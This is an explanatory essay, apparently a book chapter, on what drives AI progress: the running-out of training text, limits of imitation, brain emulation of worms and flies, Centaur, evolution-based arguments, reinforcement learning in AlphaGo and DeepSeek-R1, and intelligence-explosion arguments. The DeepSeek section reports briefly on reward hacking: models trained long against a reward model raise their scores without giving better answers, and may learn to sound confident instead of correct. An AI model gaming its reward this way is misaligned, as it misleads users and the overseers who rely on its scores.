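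Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens for the stock of text, but if training sets doubled in size every year, the largest stock in that range would last only a little over three years longer than the smallest. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Doubling every year from then on, the amount would reach 100 trillion in less than three years and 1,000 trillion in about six.

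In its first forecast, in 2022, the group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026. Fortune (2024) explains that developers have since learned to make better use of the text they have, sometimes by training on the same sources several times. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but further passes helped less and less.

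Rewording training text seems to work better than repeating it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K2, reported in 2025 that a model trained once on ten rewordings of its source texts answered about 29% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with about 24% for a model trained ten times on the originals. Developers have also licensed text that isn't free to use, as OpenAI has done with News Corp's newspapers and discussions on Reddit.

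The shortage matters because developers have improved base models by training larger networks on more text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the amount of text should grow as fast as the network, which would mean that a hundred times more computing power calls for ten times more text. Developers who run out of text can still enlarge the network, but the model will improve less for the same money. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers might sustain progress with synthetic data, learning from fields where data is plentiful, and methods that learn more from each token. The forecast covers only public text, not private documents or video.

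The forecast period had begun by late 2026, but developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell how much of the stock of human-written text they have used. The recent shift toward post-training makes the question less pressing, because much of that training uses text the models generate themselves.

### Which of these limits belong to imitation itself

DAgger is still imitation, because the program learns only what an expert would do. Compounding error is therefore a limit of learning from recordings of the expert alone, at least in tasks where the expert could recover from the program's mistakes. The brake-light problem is also a limit of learning from recordings alone, since questioning the driver or running an experiment can resolve it. Model collapse results from careless data collection, and developers can largely avoid it by keeping human text and checking what they add.

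Demonstrators can know things that the program imitating them doesn't, and this problem is harder to classify. An expert who is present can correct the program's choices, but the people who wrote the web can't say what they would have written after a model's wrong guess. For existing text, this problem is a limit of imitation itself unless developers supply the information its writers had.

The clearest limit on imitation itself is the supply of human data to copy. AI systems will reach this limit first in subjects that few people have written about, including the unsolved problems a system would have to work on to take the last step.

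Better methods can remove some of these limits, but even those may persist in practice because an expert's time is expensive. In the racing game, DAgger needed somebody who could steer a kart to provide the right steering for about 1,000 moments in each round. To train an AI researcher the same way, a developer would need good scientists to say repeatedly what they would have done next in the middle of somebody else's failing project.

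## Could a brain or evolution be copied without being understood?

What people write leaves out much of what they know, but a working copy of somebody's brain would contain that knowledge. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) compares such a copy with a language model trained on one person's diary. If you ask the model about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will probably invent one, whereas a faithful copy of the brain would either have the memory or lack it.

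### Scan, interpret, simulate

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe how engineers might copy a brain. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each one. Software would then trace the neurons (nerve cells) from slice to slice, find the synapses where they pass signals to each other, and estimate the strength of each connection. Finally, a computer would calculate how every neuron responds to its inputs from moment to moment, while a simulated body and environment supplied sights and sounds.

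Whole brain emulation is the purest case of copying without a theory, since a correct model of the brain's parts would reproduce even effects that its makers don't understand. Suppose people can see a red ball as one thing only because certain groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A correct simulation of the neurons would produce that rhythm even if its makers never thought to look for it.

The makers would still have to know how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and which details they can leave out. Leaving out details is safe only if small events average out, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. Physicists can predict a laser beam without following each atom because lasers have this property, but a forecast of turbulent water that ignores the small eddies soon goes wrong. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain doesn't have scale separation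 at any usable level.

Most experts polled at a 2007 workshop thought a brain emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between a network of neurons that fire in pulses and a model that also tracks the chemicals inside each part of a cell. Zanichelli and colleagues still list how much detail is needed as an unresolved question.

The answer also determines how much theory the makers need. If they simulated every molecule, they would need little beyond physics and chemistry, but probably no computer could do it. If they replaced each region of the brain with a program that did the same job, an ordinary computer might be enough, but they would have to know what each region did, and so would need much of the theory they had hoped to do without.

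### Forty years with a worm

The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons. John White and colleagues published its wiring diagram in 1986, after about fifteen years of work tracing neurons by hand on printed microscope images. Nobody has yet built an emulation that does everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, has a simulated worm that can crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the neurons in fine detail and steers a simulated body toward food in a realistic zigzag.

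A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not what a signal does when it arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers activated neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can also differ between two worms of the same age, so a model that combines one worm's map with another's recordings describes neither exactly.

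Another group ignored the wiring and trained networks to predict the next moment of recorded brain activity, which is imitation learning applied to neurons. With recordings from 284 worms, the predictions stayed accurate for up to about 20 seconds. If the error keeps shrinking with more data as it has so far, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

The difficulty of emulating the worm, which skeptics often cite to argue that emulation will never work, is partly due to a lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The worm is also unusual because many of its neurons send gradually varying signals instead of the sharp pulses that neurons in flies and people use.

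### What a fly's wiring can predict

Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring diagram of an adult female's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people then spent about 33 person-years correcting its mistakes.

Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the diagram into a simulation the same year. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually loses the accumulated charge, and fires if the charge reaches a threshold first. The strength of the signal from neuron i to neuron j is

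$$w_{ij} = s_i\, n_{ij}\, W$$

Here n is the number of synapses from i to j, s is +1 if neuron i excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the effect of a single synapse. The researchers took n from the wiring diagram and s from predictions about which chemical each neuron releases. They had to fit only W, which they chose so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80% of its maximum rate.

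They then compared the model with experiments on real flies, in which researchers had recorded, silenced or activated particular neurons. The model was right on 91% of 164 predictions. It had only one adjustable number, so it could hardly be tuned to match the results, and the wiring must carry much of the information about the behaviours they tested.

But those behaviours were mainly feeding and grooming, which are fairly simple and which biologists had already studied closely. The model can't learn, and its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them. It also doesn't simulate hunger, so its response to sugar can't depend on how much the animal has eaten.

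### The virtual fly of 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, posted videos of a virtual fly that walks toward food, stops to groom itself and then eats. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post that appeared two days later, is much more modest. The team, which included Shiu, had connected his brain model to an existing model of fly vision and an existing virtual body. When virtual dust lands on the fly, it activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the brain model responds. A few of the model's output neurons then make the body turn, walk, groom or eat, whereas a real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. The team set by hand how strongly each output affected the body, and the vision model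 hardly influenced what the fly did.

The program that moved the legs had learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the most lifelike part of the video came from copying behaviour rather than a brain.

The Carboncopies Foundation wants brain emulation to succeed, but its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* is severely critical. It argues that even random signals can produce what looks like fly behaviour in a body already programmed to walk. To validate an emulation, researchers would have to check that activity inside the simulated brain matches activity in a living one, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

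Scientists interviewed in The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) were not convinced either. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said the company was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted the company to test the virtual fly's behaviour against real data, and added that "the fly does not fly". Andregg had claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining the figure. It probably comes from Shiu's study, where 91% was the accuracy of predictions made by a brain model without a body. Andregg stood by his claim but conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica.

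More demonstrations followed in September, after the release of a wiring diagram of a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the diagram covers over 166,000 neurons and that software engineers immediately had the model running the video game Doom. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that seemed to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had trained on a single song, could not play others, and made little use of what it saw.

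### From flies to mice and people

Eon says it wants to emulate a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, within two years. The largest piece of mouse brain mapped down to the synapses is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. That piece is about 0.2% of the brain and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers have corrected the automatic tracing for only a small fraction of those neurons.

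The cost of mapping has fallen steeply. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate it at $16,500 per neuron for the original worm diagram and about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's neurons would cost $7 billion. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $7 billion to $21 billion for human checking alone. Mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain at $100 each would cost $8.6 trillion, although better tracing software will probably lower the price per neuron further.

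Recording a living brain is harder, because nobody can slice it up first. The most complete recordings so far capture about 80% of the neurons in young zebrafish at once, at roughly one picture a second, which is far too slow to catch single pulses. For mammals, researchers will have to work out what a neuron does from its structure, and they can't yet do this reliably even in the worm. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts the emulation of a human brain "likely a few decades away". Nobody has completely emulated even a simpler brain, so there are no past successes to base that estimate on.

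### Copying part of a brain

Researchers will know how some parts of the brain work long before anybody can copy a whole one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom worried that developers would build those parts into AI, producing what he called neuromorphic AI. A faithful copy of a kind person would presumably be kind, and engineers may be able to predict what a machine will do if they design it from principles they understand. A system that combines borrowed brain mechanisms with invented ones might have neither advantage. Bostrom concluded that promoting research on emulation could make the world less safe even if emulations were the safest kind of AI.

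The vision model in Eon's fly is a harmless example of a partial copy. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the connections between types of neuron from wiring data. They did not know many of the neurons' other properties, so they set these by training the network to detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced known features of fly vision, but it is not a copy of any particular fly.

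The leading language models already combine the two faults that Bostrom feared. They are not faithful copies of anybody, and their makers do not understand how they work. They came to be this way through copying behaviour, and data about brains has so far contributed little to them, so Bostrom's specific prediction about neuromorphic AI remains untested.

### Does Centaur model the mind or only its answers?

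Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to model human thinking without using any data from brains. Their system, Centaur, appeared in *Nature* in July 2025. They gathered transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices, such as which of two slot machines to play. They then trained a 70-billion-weight language model from Meta to predict each choice from the instructions and what the participant had done so far.

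For participants whose data it had not seen, Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments (average logarithmic penalties of 0.44 and 0.56). It also predicted people's choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or some of its rules.

Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step toward a single model of human cognition. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers disagreed. He and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a short-term memory test, while people usually recall about seven. Two systems can arrive at the same choices between slot machines in different ways, and a system with such a memory probably does not arrive at its choices the way people do.

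Sabrina Namazova and colleagues also found that Centaur's behaviour differed systematically from people's when it went through experiments by itself, although it had predicted their choices well. In the prediction tests, Centaur was always given the participant's actual choices up to that point, but when it acted alone, it had to continue from its own. AI systems that imitate human drivers also go wrong in this situation.

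In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, Centaur is a simulation, which reproduces the output, rather than an emulation, which also reproduces the internal process. It may still help psychologists find a theory. In one experiment, Binz and colleagues looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but a simple written rule did not. They used these cases to improve the rule until it predicted about as well as Centaur while remaining readable by a person, which Centaur is not.

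### The argument from evolution

Some writers, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, have taken the evolution of human intelligence as evidence that AI cannot be impossibly hard to build. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence.
2. So a process of this kind can produce it without extraordinary luck.
3. Engineers can run a similar process on computers and improve it with foresight.
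4. So engineers can probably produce intelligence too.

*How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, questions the second step. Only creatures that have evolved intelligence can ask how hard it was to evolve. Suppose the universe has 10²⁰ suitable planets, and intelligence arises on either one in ten or one in a trillion. In both cases intelligent observers exist, and they all find that evolution succeeded on their own planet.

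The observers can still learn something from this only if a disputed rule of reasoning is right. Some philosophers hold that your own existence is evidence for theories on which there are more observers. In the example, intelligence arises on 10¹⁹ planets if it evolves easily and on 10⁸ if it doesn't, so their rule favours easy evolution by a factor of 100 billion. Others reject the rule, arguing that under either theory you were bound to find yourself on a planet where intelligence arose, so you have learned nothing about which theory is true.

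Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence less affected by this problem. Octopuses, crows and apes can all solve unfamiliar problems, although their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had a very simple nervous system. Once such an ancestor existed, evolving a fair amount of intelligence apparently did not take extraordinary luck. But the ancestor may have been a rare accident, and only one of its lineages developed language and science.

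### What it would cost to run evolution again

Even if evolution did not need luck, it had a great many animals to work with and a very long time. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered simulating 10²⁵ neurons, most of which would belong to small creatures such as insects and worms. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 calculations a second. To repeat a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to run everything a billion times faster than life:

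$$10^{25} \times 10^{3} \times 10^{9} = 10^{37} \text{ calculations per second}$$

Bostrom estimated that repeating evolution in a year would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ calculations per second, or about 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ calculations in total. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ calculations. That is about 200 trillion times Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for training Grok 4, one of the largest runs up to 2025.

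These figures cover only nervous systems, and simulating bodies and their surroundings would take more computation. But engineers could skip much of what evolution did. Natural selection also had to produce resistance to disease, and testing a small change often took an animal's whole lifetime. Nobody knows how much computation skipping such work would save, so the estimates are poor evidence of how much building AI would need.

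### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

The computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed in *AI-GAs* (2019) that researchers copy the outline of evolution without its biological details. Like Sutton, he saw learned methods replacing hand-designed ones, and he suggested extending this trend to all of AI research by building an algorithm that starts out simple and eventually generates general AI. The algorithm would have to search for good network designs, good ways of learning, and good environments to learn in. He thought researchers had paid the least attention to environments.

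Clune and several colleagues had already built a small system that generated environments, in this case obstacle courses for simulated two-legged walkers. It kept the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for its current walkers, and regularly tested walkers from one course on another. Some walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained only on those courses could not. Crossing a course sometimes required a skill that a walker could learn only on a different one.

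Clune argued that this approach might be the fastest way to general AI, and that it was worth pursuing even if it was slower, because it could show how intelligence arises. He has since worked on AI agents that rewrite their own code.

His proposal requires some understanding of evolution, though not a theory of intelligence. Life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years, while simulated evolution usually finds a few innovations and then stalls. Researchers don't know which features of the natural world explain this difference, just as neuroscientists don't know which details of a neuron they can safely leave out.

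## What does trial and error add to imitation?

Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, like evolution, but it is much faster on a neural network because it can use gradient descent. Developers of language models apply it to networks that have already learned to imitate people.

### Imitating your own successes

The network makes many attempts at a task, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, give the rule, called the policy gradient, as

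$$\Delta\rho \;\propto\; \frac{\partial \log p_\rho(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \rho}\, z$$

Here ρ is the network's weights and Δρ is the change to them. The situation at step t is s_t, the action the network took is a_t, and p_ρ is the probability the network assigned to that action. The fraction is the direction in which a small change to the weights would most increase the logarithm of this probability. In Go, z is +1 if the network won the game and −1 if it lost. So every move it played becomes a little more likely after a win and a little less likely after a loss. This also makes good moves in lost games less likely, but good moves turn up more often in wins, so over many games they become more likely.

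If a person chose a_t and z is always 1, the formula becomes the rule for behaviour cloning. A network trained by policy gradient in effect imitates its own successes and learns to avoid what it did in its failures.

For a language model, s_t is the text so far and a_t is the next token. DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), had its model write 16 answers to each question and replaced z with a comparison inside the group:

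$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r_i is the score of answer i and std is the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0, each right answer gets 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is right, it gets 3.87, so rare successes count for more. But if all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than average and the model learns nothing from the question.

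The main reason to imitate first is that trial and error needs some successes to learn from. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network with random weights would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A model that is right 2% of the time will get at least one right answer in 28% of its groups of 16 attempts, which is plenty to learn from. If it is right once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 contains a right answer.

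Imitation also gives a model much more information than trial and error does, as Turing saw. A score of right or wrong carries at most one bit, however long the attempt, while a human text supplies a correction at every token.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof that reinforcement learning often cannot succeed unless the base model already has a reasonable probability of giving good answers. Robots show a similar pattern. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) compared stages of a robot's imitation training where it succeeded about equally often on a first try. Reinforcement learning worked better from the stages where the robot succeeded more often when given many tries.

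### Two Go programs

DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned by imitation. Silver, Huang and their colleagues trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted 57% of the moves that expert players made in games it had not seen. They then improved a copy of the network with the policy gradient, in games against earlier versions of itself. The copy won more than 80% of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest freely available Go program, compared with 11% for the best earlier network trained by imitation alone.

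The finished program used the imitator anyway. AlphaGo looked ahead by exploring moves that a network suggested, and this worked better with the imitator's suggestions than with the stronger network's. The researchers guessed that people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. This loss of variety also occurs in language models.

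*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that DeepMind trained without human games. It started with random weights and was given only the rules. For each move, it ran 1,600 simulated continuations guided by its network. The moves this search preferred were usually much better than those the network would have picked by itself, so the researchers trained the network to predict them, along with the winner of the game. The improved network then made the next search better, and the cycle repeated. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

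The researchers also trained a network of the same design on human games. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did (54.3% correct against 49.0%), but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day. The human games came from amateurs, which may partly explain the network's weakness. A stronger program, AlphaGo Master, used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero but also learned from human games. It had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, but a larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11.

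AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals have long played, and later chose previously unknown variations over them. Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

AlphaGo Zero could learn without first imitating human players because of two features of Go. First, a player who competes against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, and somebody wins every game, so even random play yields as many successes as failures. A hard mathematics problem, by contrast, doesn't become easier to suit a beginner. Second, the rules of Go let a program try out moves and see exactly where they lead. Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from this search. Its rating was 5,185 with search and 3,055 without, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning three games in four.

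### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek did something similar with language, but started from a base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. To make R1-Zero, it gave this model problems in mathematics, programming and logic without worked solutions, and rewarded it for right answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. Training took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

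On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When it answered each question 16 times and submitted its most common answer, it scored 86.7%. The first version of the paper gave the single-answer score as 71.0%, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) repeats that figure. The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, as it began to check its work and try other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly started using the word "wait" much more often.

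R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through an argument. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, by alternating imitation with reinforcement learning. In AlpacaEval, shown in the last column, a language model judges answers to everyday requests.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% | – |
| R1-Zero: reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
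| R1, after copying a few thousand readable examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| after reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| after copying more examples, including general writing | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| after reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests | 79.8% | 87.6% |

A few thousand examples were enough to take the base model most of the way in mathematics, which suggests that it already had much of the ability. DeepSeek largely agrees, saying that its base model had seen a great deal of written reasoning and could therefore produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in its training text contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The model also didn't have to learn to check its work from scratch, since *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites two studies that found checking and backtracking in base models.

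### Could the base model already do it?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether this kind of training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on those it could already solve. They gave each model many tries at every problem and counted the problem as solved if any try succeeded. A model that is right with probability p on each try succeeds at least once in k tries with probability

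$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of solving it at least once in 64 tries. So a model can fail a problem almost every time and still be able to solve it.

Suppose a base model is right 2% of the time on each of ten problems. After training, it is right 60% of the time on six of them and never on the other four. Its average score on a single try rises from 2% to 36%, but the share of problems it can expect to solve at least once in 64 tries falls from 73% to 60%.

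Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. On the AIME, the base models could also solve nearly every problem that their trained versions solved. The researchers read a base model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest problems it got right in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. By contrast, a model distilled from R1, by training on R1's reasoning, solved more problems than its base model at every number of tries, presumably because R1 supplied something new.

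*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries. But it was right 23.5% of the time on a single try, so these problems were never far beyond its ability.

Even if reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable, that may be most of what its users need, because solving a problem once in 128 tries is useful only to someone who can tell which try is right. A programmer with a good set of tests could run the base model many times and keep an answer that passes, but a patient given 128 diagnoses, one of them correct, is no better off.

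### Longer training and new combinations

The best-known reply is *ProRL*, published by researchers at Nvidia in May 2025. They started with a model of 1.5 billion weights that had been distilled from R1, so it had already imitated a strong reasoner. They trained it for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science questions and logic puzzles, and reported that it then solved some kinds of problem that the starting model failed at, however many attempts it made. The gains were largest on tasks where the starting model had done worst. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much longer training would change their result. Neither group tested models as large, or training as extensive, as the leading companies use.

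Other replies concern combinations of skills. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, who taught a model two functions, f and g, but never showed it f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning taught it to combine them, and it could then combine other functions in the same way. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a puzzle in which the player reaches a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers. Their models learned to handle more numbers than in training, and expressions with an unfamiliar structure, although some structures remained hard. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of problems, where the second depends on the answer to the first, got better at chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights went from 40% to 69% on these chains, and one with 30 billion from 58% to 78%.

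*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation in which both sides are partly right. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a base model gets each step right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 100,000 tries, so its chance of solving it in 64 tries is under 0.1%. If training on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it solves the five-step problem 59% of the time. Training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve a problem it almost never solved before.

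The model still has to come across a complete solution, either in its own attempts or in worked examples. Qu tested small models that had mastered every step of a task separately, and reinforcement learning taught them nothing about the whole task if they never completed it. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps got them started, and after that reinforcement learning helped a great deal. If a model lacks one of the steps, Qu expects that it will have to learn that step by other means first.

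Reinforcement learning does not always cause the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that it reduced the number of problems a model could solve in 32 tries if the model had first copied worked solutions, but increased that number if it came directly after next-token prediction. The copying stage can't fully explain the narrowing, though, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues studied had also skipped it.

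Evidence from inside the networks is thinner. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model gave, but not how it represented errors in arithmetic. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that appeared only after training, and presents them as new reasoning abilities. But one responds to the phrase "we can write" and another to a stock phrase for announcing the final answer, so some may reflect little more than a change of style.

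Current evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes language models' existing abilities more reliable, which can let the models combine them in ways they couldn't before. Evidence that it produces new methods is weak. In *OMEGA* (2025), it improved models on separate mathematical skills, but their scores stayed near zero on most problems that required a different strategy. The models were small by current standards. AlphaGo Zero did find new strategies. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that such discoveries come from reinforcement learning combined with search, interaction or new information. AlphaGo Zero's search regularly found moves that its network would hardly ever have played without it.

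### The era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on Go, and Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", want AI to follow AlphaGo Zero's example much more widely. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents "will acquire superhuman capabilities by learning predominantly from experience". They argue that human data can't contain theorems and scientific breakthroughs that people haven't yet discovered. Their agents would act over months or years and learn from the consequences. The rewards would come from measurements of the world instead of people's opinions of an answer. For example, an agent asked to improve somebody's fitness might be rewarded according to the person's heart rate, sleep and number of steps.

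Their main example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs that a program can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people, then generated 100 million of its own. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised around a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

In *Entry #3*, the blogger Gerard Sans accuses the essay of dismissing profound difficulties and describing machines in misleadingly human terms. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, criticised reinforcement learning for using a single score at the end of a long attempt to judge every step, which he compared to sucking supervision through a straw. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, objected that the essay has no adequate plan for choosing rewards that would make such agents do what people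 intend.

Gaining experience in the world is also slow. AlphaGo Zero needed about five million games in its first run, and R1-Zero needed about as many answers, but a computer can produce that many games or answers in days or weeks. A company that ran 1,000 medical trials at a time, each lasting a month, would need some 400 years to complete five million. Agents could learn in simulations instead, as AlphaGo Zero did, but somebody has to know enough about the body to write the simulation. Without one, agents would need to learn far more from each attempt than present systems do.

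### When nobody can check the answer

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on problems where a simple program could check the result. It did not use a neural network to score the reasoning because, in its experience, a model trained for long against such a network learns to exploit the network's mistakes. For tasks without a reliable check, such as writing, DeepSeek used examples prepared by people and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

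The usual substitute for a check is a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to give the better one a higher score. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, using an earlier DeepSeek model to pick the better answer in each. It used such scores only in the last 400 of the final 1,700 training steps, because with longer training R1 learned to raise its scores without giving better answers. R1 still improved greatly on everyday requests, which R1-Zero had handled badly despite its skill at mathematics.

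A reward model is also an imitator, because it learns to predict somebody's judgement. Training a system with one can still take it beyond its demonstrators, since many people can recognize a good joke or a clear explanation that they could not have written. But the system can't reliably improve beyond what the judge can recognize. If reviewers tend to prefer confident answers to correct ones, the system will learn to sound confident.

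Developers can sometimes turn a vague task into one whose result can be checked, for instance by asking for a proof in a language that lets a program verify it. This is harder in science, because a program can verify that an experiment ran and that its statistics are right, but not that the experiment was worth doing.

### Does this require a theory of intelligence?

Trial and error requires even less understanding of how to do a task than imitation does, because it doesn't need a person who can already do it. DeepSeek only had to recognize right answers to the problems it gave its model, without knowing how to solve them, and AlphaGo Zero's makers gave it no Go strategy.

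Trial and error requires more understanding of the goal than imitation does. An imitator can learn to write a good essay from good essays, without anybody saying what makes them good. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and whoever writes the score has to know what success is, at least well enough to recognize it. In Go, one paragraph of the rules defines success. Deutsch thought we would need a better philosophy of knowledge before anybody could write a test for a good explanation of something nobody yet understands.

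Legg and Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to earn rewards across many environments, so reinforcement learning at least trains AI for something close to a formal definition of intelligence. But the definition doesn't specify which rewards to use or how to learn from them efficiently, and developers have worked out both largely by experiment. Trial and error is therefore about as free of theory as imitation. It lets developers train AI to do things that people can't demonstrate, as long as somebody can tell whether the result is good.

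## Under what conditions would AI research done by AI accelerate?

A program can check many results in AI research, such as whether a change to the training code lets a network reach the same score with less computing power. AI systems can therefore learn much of this work by trial and error. If they take it over from people, progress may speed up once. But it will keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI speeds up later research more than using up an easy idea slows it down.

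### From Good's sentence to an argument

Good claimed in 1965 that once a machine could outdo people at designing machines, an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers turned this sentence into an argument that critics can dispute step by step. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build a machine as intelligent as they are.
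2. If they do, a machine more intelligent than people will soon follow.
3. If that happens, a machine far more intelligent than people will soon follow.
4. So there will be a machine far more intelligent than people.

Chalmers added that a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest could stop the process at any step.

The second premise depends on how people build the first machine. Chalmers expected them to use an extendible method, one they can improve to get more intelligent results. Having children produces intelligent beings but isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. Copying human behaviour wouldn't be extendible either if it always stopped at the human level.

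The third premise holds only if the ability to design machines keeps up with intelligence. Suppose a machine can design a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the successor can do the same, and so on. Intelligence then grows without limit. But if each gain is only half as large as the last (10%, 5%, 2.5%, ...), no machine will ever be more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

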